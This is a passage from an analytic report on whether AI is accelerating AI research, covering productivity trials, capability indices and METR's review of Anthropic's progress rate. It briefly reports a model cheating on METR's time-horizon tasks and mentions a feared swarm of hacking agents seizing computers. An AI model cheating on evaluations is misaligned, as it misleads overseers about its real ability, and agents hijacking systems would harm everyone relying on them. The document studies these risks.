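This is Amdahl's law. If s is 12 and p is 55 per cent, the project takes 0.45 + 0.046 = 0.496 of its original time, so it runs about twice as fast. Nobody has measured the 55 per cent, which is roughly the value that makes the polls consistent with a doubling.

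| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 12 | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 55% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 3.0 times | 3.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 95% | 3.5 times | 4.8 times | 7.7 times | 20 times |

Between the Mythos 5 poll and the October one, the reported gain on tasks that AI speeds up (s) rose from about 6 to about 12. If those tasks make up 55 per cent of the work (p), that increase makes the whole project only 9 per cent faster. Raising p from 55 to 80 per cent while s stays at 6 makes it more than 60 per cent faster. A developer that wants early warning of a large acceleration should therefore pay more attention to which tasks AI still can't speed up than to how fast it does the others.

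The formula also helps explain why Anthropic's estimate was so much lower than its staff's. In its August risk report, the company judged that AI did not yet make its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even if staff were 6 times as fast at the tasks they had in mind, the company could be right as long as those tasks made up less than 60 per cent of the work.

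The rest of the work includes waiting for chips and experiments, deciding what the results mean and checking what AI has produced. Anthropic writes that human review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

Amdahl's law can also underestimate the gain, because it assumes that people keep doing every kind of work in the same proportions. When code takes less time to write, researchers may write much more of it, for example to test ideas they would once have settled by guessing. Suppose coding took up a third of a researcher's time and AI made it 8 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives an overall gain of 1.4 times. In the Cobb-Douglas model, which is common in economics, she keeps spending a third of her time on coding, produces 8 times as much code, and gets twice as much done overall (8^(1/3) = 2).

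In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses standard economic assumptions to argue that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers an uplift above 2. The argument has some force. Nobody claims that researchers' other work has also risen eightfold, so they must be producing far more code for each idea or experiment than before. How much they gain depends on what the extra code is worth.

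Uplift and acceleration also have different starting points. Staff compare working with AI to working without it, while METR compares October 2026 with a period that ended a year earlier, when staff already used some AI. If AI makes research twice as fast today and made it 1.1 times as fast in the earlier period, it contributes a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8, to the acceleration.

### Studies that compared felt gains with output

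The best-known evidence against trusting people's own estimates comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the programmers estimated how long each task would take before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. They recorded their screens and reported their time. The trial could not be blinded, because the programmers necessarily knew whether they had AI.

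According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but it had increased their time by 19 per cent. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

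The measured slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models. But people may misjudge their speed just as badly with better tools, since AI can make work feel easier without making it faster. Even so, dividing the 12-fold figure by 1.5 wouldn't correct it, because Anthropic's staff have much more practice with AI and do different work.

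METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. And it could no longer reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once.

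Some programmers who did take part withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would make her 4 times as fast on five of them and 1.2 times as fast on the others, or about 1.8 times as fast overall. If she withholds the first five, the trial will measure a speedup of only 1.2 times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up materially, probably by more than the raw data suggest, but that the method no longer gives a reliable figure.

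In another study at METR, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on their gains from AI. An upper limit is easier to estimate than the actual gain, because transcripts show what the AI did but not whether anyone would have done the task without it.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, the same gap would appear if AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and coding were about 36 per cent of the work of getting a release out. But releases and downloads depend on marketing and on what users want, which have no exact equivalent inside an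 AI company. Anthropic, for example, can use extra code in its own research the same day, without having to find customers for it.

Code can also pass its tests without being good enough to use. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A company that counted every passing change as finished work would overestimate how much AI had done for it.

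### Testing whether AI caused the acceleration

ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's tentative judgement, based on several kinds of evidence, is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. A developer could test that estimate more directly. The costs below suggest that it could afford to, though they are based on invented numbers.

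A developer can compare the teams that use AI most with those that use it least. Suppose the high-use teams went from 10 useful improvements a quarter to 22, while the low-use teams went from 10 to 14. The low-use teams' 1.4-fold increase roughly shows what everyone gained from better data and more chips. The high-use teams' output rose 2.2-fold, so their extra use of AI would account for a factor of about 1.6. The comparison needs only existing records and perhaps two analysts for a month. But the high-use teams may have work that suits AI best, or they may have received more chips. If the low-use teams benefit from tools that the others built, the comparison will also miss part of AI's effect.

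A developer can avoid the first two problems by choosing at random which teams get a new model first. When Anthropic's promised 14-day wait ends, the company could give the model to a random half of its teams and make the others wait another two weeks. If teams work 20 per cent faster with the new model than with the old one, the company would lose less than one working day of research to the delay. Two weeks is too short to see the effect on finished models, but long enough to compare how many experiments the teams complete.

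To measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, a developer has to have some researchers, chosen at random, work without it. Research output varies greatly from week to week. If output in a typical week is about double or half the average, it would take about 500 person-weeks with AI and 500 without to estimate the gain to within about 9 per cent. If AI doubles output, the company would lose the equivalent of 250 person-weeks of AI-assisted research, or half a week's work for 500 researchers.

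Getting honest participation would be harder, because staff could save their most AI-friendly tasks for the weeks when they have AI, which would make it look more useful than it is. To prevent this, they would have to list their tasks before learning which ones they must do without AI, as METR's programmers did in 2025. Managers could instead set everyone the same task, as METR did in its November pilot, but then the result might not apply to ordinary research. A trial like this also measures individuals, so it cannot show what would happen if the whole company lost AI and the queue for chips disappeared.

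**Accounting for compute.** A developer can also estimate how much of its progress its other resources explain. It would train small models with the same computing power but different past training methods, say one from each of the last 12 months. The differences between the models would show how quickly the methods improved. If each run used a hundredth of the computing power of a full-sized run, all 12 would use about 12 per cent of it. This is the most expensive of these tests, though a developer with good records of its methods' efficiency could repeat fewer of the runs.

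The company would then trace the largest improvements back to the people and agents that found them, and estimate how much later each would have come without AI. It would also have to allow for growth in staff and computing power for experiments. These estimates would still take judgement, and researchers may give too much credit to a tool they like, or too little if they want the credit themselves.

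The developer can check these results against each other. Suppose the methods are improving three times as fast as before, but in a randomized trial AI makes researchers only 1.3 times as productive. Then either other causes produced most of the acceleration, or AI helps the company in ways that a trial of individuals doesn't measure, such as agents running experiments overnight. Looking at what the agents found on their own would help decide between these explanations.

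## What public benchmarks show about the rate of progress

Outsiders see none of these internal records, but they have test scores for released models. To work out a rate of progress from those scores, they first have to put models from different years on one scale.

### How a capability index works

Few models from 2023 and 2026 have been tested on the same benchmarks, because the best models reach the top of the scale on most benchmarks within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A capability index can still compare them by using the scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one.

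The usual method assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve. If θ is a model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability, the expected share of correct answers is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the answers right.

Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy test. A second model scores 90 per cent on that test and 20 per cent on a hard one. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 60 per cent. If a is 1 for both tests, the formula places the second model 2.2 units above the old one. The hard test's difficulty is 1.4 units above the second model, and the new model is 0.4 units above that. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although the two never took the same test.

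The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that together best fit all the scores, so a new result can change an old model's ECI score. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, ECI scores are meaningful only when models are compared with each other. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

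In theory, a ten-point gain on Epoch AI's index is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other quantities may not rise by equal amounts when the index does. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year would raise the horizon from one hour to 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two.

Whether the line is straight also depends on the curve assumed to link the scale to test scores. A statistician could stretch the upper end of the scale and adjust the curves to match. The predicted test scores would be exactly the same, but the line would bend upwards. A change in slope is therefore more convincing if it also appears on a measure built in a different way.

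### The acceleration of 2024

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for such a change on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can fit past data without predicting well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date and tested it on later models, mainly those from the next six months. It then moved the cutoff to the next model's release and repeated the test.

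On three of the measures, the study found strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

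The results held when Epoch AI measured progress by day instead of by model, so more frequent model releases don't explain them. But several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted progress well. The study shows that progress sped up, but not whether it sped up once or is still accelerating.

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, almost two years before the summer of 2026. AI-assisted research probably had little to do with that acceleration, since Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025. At the time, developers were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and letting models use more computing power on each answer.

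The size of the acceleration is less certain. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores grew by 14 points a year among record-setting reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning ones, a ratio of 2.3. But the non-reasoning trend starts with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Starting from an unusually good model makes later growth look slower. An earlier Epoch AI analysis compared the best scores before and after April 2024 and found that growth had become about 90 per cent faster.

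### The public index in 2026

If progress across the industry sped up again in the summer of 2026, the best public scores should have started to rise above the 14-point line. The table lists every model that set a record from January to September.

| Model | Release | Score | Epoch AI's trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.5 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
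| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 164 | 165.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166 | 165.3 | +0.7 |

For 12 weeks in the summer, no new model beat Fable 5, and by the end of August the record was about two months behind the trend. Astra then returned the record to the trend line. Both September models scored close to the line, and this is a fair test of the trend because Epoch AI had drawn the line before it had either score. From GPT-5 to Astra, the record rose by 16 points in just under 13 months, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's separate page on Astra gives a score of 167, and with that score the rate would be nearly 16 points a year.

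One company can speed up without the industry's record rising any faster. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by 14 points a year. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 it rose by 23 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. Part of this speedup was catching up, because Opus 4.5 was 3 points below the record when it came out and Fable 5 set a new one. The result also depends on where the period ends. Extending it to Fable 5.1 lowers the gain to 18 points a year, 1.3 times the earlier rate.

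A single score also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI's page on Alexander Barry, the statistician who runs the index, gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. If software skill matters most for speeding up AI research, the overall index may not show an early change.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons also show faster growth from about 2024. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If growth had been steadily exponential, these figures would be about the same. Later estimates are closer to four months (about 120 days), so they are not evidence that the doubling time shortened again in 2026.

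The horizon is no longer much use for measuring the very best models. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Todd notes that the longest task in the set takes a person about 30 hours. The set has few tasks near the limit, so an estimate can depend on whether a model happens to solve two or three of them.

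Cheating adds a larger uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. If evaluators count such an attempt as a failure, they may penalise a model that could have solved the task honestly. If they count it as a success, they credit the model with work it did not do. The two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at one doubling every 89 days.

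### Fields that moved faster

Models' hacking ability exceeded its trend in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found this on its own cyber tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In June, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be seven months ahead of past trends at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a system (quoted in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31*). Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model had become at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Anthropic's programme for finding them had probably come with a surge in spending.

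Both findings predate the summer, so they can't confirm Amodei's date. They still matter to his argument because the danger he describes is a swarm of agents hijacking computers. If hacking ability alone is seven months ahead of trend, defenders have seven fewer months to prepare, even if the average across all fields is on trend.

AI has also improved quickly at freelance work, such as architectural drawings, video and data analysis. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the benchmark's creators produced the figures. More than half of the gain is the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3 per cent) and Fable 5 (16.1 per cent), which Anthropic released 12 days apart. Because the rise depends so much on one model, it is weak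 evidence about the underlying rate of progress.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

In the spring, Todd concluded that it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun. He considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's big jump on Anthropic's index. It might have been a fluke, or it might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Models might have learned general skills that would make progress on long tasks faster and faster. Or AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast. He found the first two most plausible and thought the measured gains in researchers' productivity were too small to support the last.

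Todd also listed results that would help settle the matter, and two are now available. The first is METR's estimate of Mythos Preview's 80 per cent time horizon, which was three to four hours, compared with the roughly six hours implied by Anthropic's index. The second is whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above trend and Fable 5 was 0.5 points above, both well within the normal scatter. These results make it less likely that Mythos Preview marked the start of a much faster trend across the industry.

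At the time, some people cited a chart by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos Preview on the old ECI trend. A reader replied to Todd that the chart only converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so it was not a second measurement. Epoch AI's September data still had no score for the model.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* has since questioned whether benchmarks measure useful ability at all. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about agents' work inside the companies, he estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons he derives from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

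That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Naam estimated the long horizons by converting index scores at 5 points per doubling, rather than using METR measurements. METR also times skilled people who may not know the field, and Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a gap of three or four times. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives some support to his view of current ability. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

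Performance on benchmarks and on real work could be improving at the same rate despite a gap between them, so the gap alone doesn't show that progress is slower than it looks. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. For longer tasks, however, the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

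A rough calculation shows that both can be right. It assumes that typical lengths for the two groups of tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that the success rate falls along an S-shaped curve with each doubling of length.

| Horizon at OpenAI, estimated from the two groups | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 per cent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

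The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. On this estimate, agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but hardly more reliable on short ones. The calculation extrapolates a long way from two data points, from hours down to minutes, although its last figure happens to agree with Naam's. The 80 per cent figure matters most to people who want to hand work to AI without checking it. For research where a computer can easily test every attempt, a 46 per cent success rate may already be very useful.

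Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but thinks much of its gain on public tests came from catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is about the cause of the acceleration, so it would not refute a claim that progress is faster.

Expansión reported that in September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of today's AI methods, disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence. He was disputing the level AI has reached, not how fast it is improving.

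### Why public data can't settle recent months

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes to sceptics that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders cannot test those models.

Public models' scores measure ability less precisely as a benchmark saturates. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. By June, Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Near the maximum score, a large difference in ability changes the score very little. In a simple model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 per cent on this tier locates an AI model on the Epoch Capabilities Index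 (ECI) to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95 per cent locates it only to within 4. At 14 ECI points a year, 4 points is more than three months of progress.

The tests also change. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems this year (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). A model can't get full marks on a test whose answer key is wrong, so anyone who compares an old score with one from the corrected test may mistake the correction for progress.

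Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, revised its index twice in the week after Astra's release. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Astra went from 61 points to 55 and then 53, while Fable 5.1 went from 66 to 57 and then 53. The scores fell because the company had added harder tests and dropped one that models had saturated, not because either model had changed. Someone who compared Astra's new score with an older model's old score would have greatly underestimated progress. The ECI largely avoids this by rescoring all its models together, but rescoring can also change the earlier trend.

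Even perfect tests would produce few data points. A new model has taken the lead on the ECI 17 times since February 2024 and typically kept it for about seven weeks, so three months would bring perhaps two new records. With so few points, the estimated speed-up depends heavily on where an analyst decides the trend changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that, with Mythos Preview included, progress on Anthropic's index sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend started at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it started one model later, at Opus 4.6.

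### How long outsiders have to wait

Epoch AI's September analysis can be used to estimate how long an acceleration would take to show. It gives a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90 per cent of the time if the old trend continues. Suppose growth had doubled on 1 July, to about 28 points a year. A model exactly on the new trend line would have scored about 173.6 in mid-November, still below the range's upper limit of about 174.3 for that date. Models on the new line would exceed the range only from about mid-December, more than five months after the change. An acceleration of 1.5 times would take longer to show.

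Outsiders must also wait for developers to release their models. In November, Anthropic still had not released a model it had finished training in July. If developers hold back their best models for three or four months, outsiders could detect a doubling that began in July 2026 from public scores by about the spring of 2027. By then, more than half of the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared a swarm could take over the internet would have passed.

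The 2024 acceleration took longer to confirm. METR wrote in March 2025 that growth in time horizons might have sped up in 2024, but it based this on only six models. Its January 2026 update, which used more models and longer tasks, supported the idea, and Epoch AI published a comparison of several measures that April.

Public data show that progress sped up in 2024, that the best released models stayed close to the new trend until September 2026, and that hacking ability moved ahead of its own trend in the spring. They can't yet show whether the models developers were training in the summer improved faster. Developers could make this easier to check later by publishing the date each model finished training, so that outsiders could test the model after its release and plot its score at that earlier date.

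OpenAI has suggested a measure that would not depend on benchmarks. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time, and proposed using that to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The measure doesn't rely on a set of questions that models may eventually answer almost perfectly, and a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends.

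Perplexity figures would be comparable only if companies used the same hidden text and split it into words and fragments in the same way. The figures would also not reflect improvements from later stages of training, which account for much of the progress since 2024. A developer could therefore slow its pretraining and report slower improvement in perplexity while its finished models improved at an accelerating rate.

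## METR's inside review of Anthropic's rate of progress

Anthropic let METR see its newest models' scores before releasing the models. On 5 November 2026, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, whose results a computer program or another AI model can grade.

### How METR carried out the review

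According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and met often with two researchers who, METR believes, know more than anyone else at the company about measuring AI's effect on its research. Those two also collected data for METR and commented on its analysis.

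METR saw model scores, staff surveys and data on computing power, as well as how much more efficient each stage of training had become, which employees had produced which advances, and what research AI had done on its own. It called this access "unprecedented". But Anthropic withheld a few relevant items that it considered too sensitive, and some subjects were avoided in the interviews. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's own test results and could have repeated any systematic mistake in the company's scoring. It did see sample tasks and answers, which would have helped it notice some mistakes.

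METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. AI companies give it free use of their models, and in this review METR used Anthropic's mostly to analyse data. METR's need for future access is probably a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic than the free use. Even so, METR published findings that the company can't have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

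### How much faster

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This kind of confidence interval reflects how far the scores scatter around the trend. It doesn't account for uncertainty about the method, including which models to choose and when the trend changed. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Its team disagreed about the evidence, though most of those who worked on the project settled on about 2.

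The whole range is above 1, so there is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence of how much, which matters for the decision to slow down. The table applies METR's figures to the earlier example, in which the dangerous level was 15 points away, growth had been 15 points a year and the safeguards needed nine months.

| Acceleration | What the figure is | Months until the dangerous level | Safeguards |
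|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest result from varying the method | 10.9 | 1.9 months to spare |
| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's overall judgement | 9.2 | About a week to spare |
| 1.4 times | Estimate with all developers' models | 8.6 | About two weeks late |
| 1.9 times | Main estimate | 6.3 | 2.7 months late |
| 3 times | High end of METR's overall judgement | 4.0 | 5 months late |

At the low end of METR's judgement, the developer in the example would not need to slow down, but at the high end it would have to cut its growth by more than half.

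### Anthropic's rate and the industry's rate

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's best score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year since. Suppose also that the best score from any company rose by 13.5 points a year before that date and by the same 19 points in the year since, because Anthropic's newest models now hold the record. Progress then sped up by a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry. The factors differ only because Anthropic's scores were rising more slowly than the industry's before October 2025.

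If Anthropic's models were really improving by about 13.5 points a year in that period and the index understated their progress, the company has sped up by only about 1.4 times. The index could have understated it by containing few tests of the things Anthropic's early models did well.

Tuning would distort the industry's figure instead. Suppose rivals trained their models to do well on benchmark-style questions, which added 3 points to their scores without making the models more useful. When Anthropic's less tuned models took the record, it would no longer include those 3 points. The record would therefore rise by 3 points less over the year than the models' real ability did, and 1.4 would be too low.

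New tests could help decide between these explanations. If rivals tune their models more, Anthropic's lead should be larger on tests that no developer has seen than on familiar ones.

The 1.4 may also be too low because METR reviewed only Anthropic, so its industry figure probably leaves out models that rivals had finished but not released. But the industry's rate matters more than Anthropic's for judging how soon the world needs safeguards, because the first dangerous model could come from any developer. Anthropic's rate is more useful for deciding what Anthropic should do under its own policy.

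### Faster than which period

METR compared Anthropic's current rate of progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Progress may well have been faster at the end of that period than at the beginning, so the comparison doesn't establish the claim in many news reports that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR also put the result another way, saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did from October 2023 to October 2025. Suppose its score rose by 8 points in the first of those two years and 12 in the second. The past year's gain would then be 20 points, which is twice the two-year average but only 1.7 times the gain of the year before. A safety team that had planned for another 12 points would have underestimated progress by less than the word "doubling" suggests.

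The second year was probably faster. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up when reasoning models appeared in September 2024, about six months into METR's baseline period. So part of the acceleration in METR's review may be the later part of that industry-wide speedup.

The baseline also depends on where it starts. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and if that model was unusually good for its time, growth measured from it will look slow. One reason METR gives for thinking that 1.9 might be too high is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

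A later baseline would avoid some of these problems, but it would contain fewer models, so the earlier rate would be less certain. METR could show how much the choice of baseline matters by publishing the estimate for several starting dates.

### Tasks that a computer can grade

The AECI mainly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Developers can train models on millions of such tasks, because a program can reward each correct answer without a person reading it. This is harder to do for "messy" work, such as deciding which research project to fund or calming an angry customer. Models may therefore improve much faster on the index than at messy work.

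Suppose a developer's models improve twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks and no faster on messy ones. If the two kinds matter equally, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. Which figure is more useful depends on the danger. Finding and exploiting software flaws is a well-specified task, since an attack either works or fails, so the higher figure is more relevant to a swarm of hacking agents. It is less relevant to persuading voters or running a company, which are messier tasks.

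The index can also understate progress. In its report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that AECI growth has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world effects, which is one reason to think the estimate is too low. A small gain in reliability can have a large effect if it lets people stop checking a model's work. A model that makes a mistake in one step out of 100 will complete a 100-step job without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to about 61 per cent.

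METR has since published evidence on models that anyone can use. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests that skills that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The rapid improvement supports the direction of METR's finding at Anthropic, but the difficulty of measuring it means that the next estimate may be no more precise than this one.

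### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. This can be true even if Anthropic used more and more compute, because steady growth in compute can explain continued progress without explaining why progress sped up.

This leaves several possible causes besides AI, including more researchers, better data and more chips for experiments. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Its interviews and Anthropic's surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, though METR found the staff's answers hard to interpret.

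The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in speed, so any estimate of AI's effect on the rate of progress depends on two uncertain numbers, the share and the size of the increase.

| Total acceleration | With AI alone, if it caused half of the increase | With AI alone, if it caused 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |

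AI may therefore have sped up progress by about 15 to 160 per cent compared with the baseline period. The low end is close to Greenblatt's April estimate of AI's contribution, so METR's range does not rule out his figure.

Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying there were "some signs" that research done entirely by AI would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish understands METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So METR found partial recursive self-improvement at Anthropic, with people still choosing the direction and doing some of the work.

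### Whether anything will slow progress in the next year

A large acceleration is surprising in theory because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing computing power. METR thought that speeding up overall progress substantially would probably require a notable increase in some other input. It reached its conclusion despite that expectation, which makes the conclusion a little more credible than the same finding from people who had predicted it.

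The same theory suggests that the acceleration might not last. METR looked for four things that could stop further progress over the next 12 months:

- **Algorithms.** Researchers might run out of better training methods.
- **Training compute.** Anthropic might not have enough chips to train larger models.
- **Experiment compute.** AI might propose many more ideas than the company has chips to test.
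- **Data.** Models might run out of useful material to learn from.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It concluded that progress was at significant risk of accelerating further, but that it might be missing something important. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its latest view.

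This part of the review matters most for deciding whether to slow down now, and outsiders can check almost none of it. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The items Anthropic withheld from METR might also have included signs of a bottleneck. A company that knew it was about to run short of something essential would have an obvious commercial reason to keep that secret.

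Even without a bottleneck, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. If AI doubles the speed of Anthropic's research but never speeds it up further, progress will continue at the new speed. Acceleration will continue only if each improvement in the models speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what was left out.

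METR acknowledges that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal for questions this important. Much of the undisclosed evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

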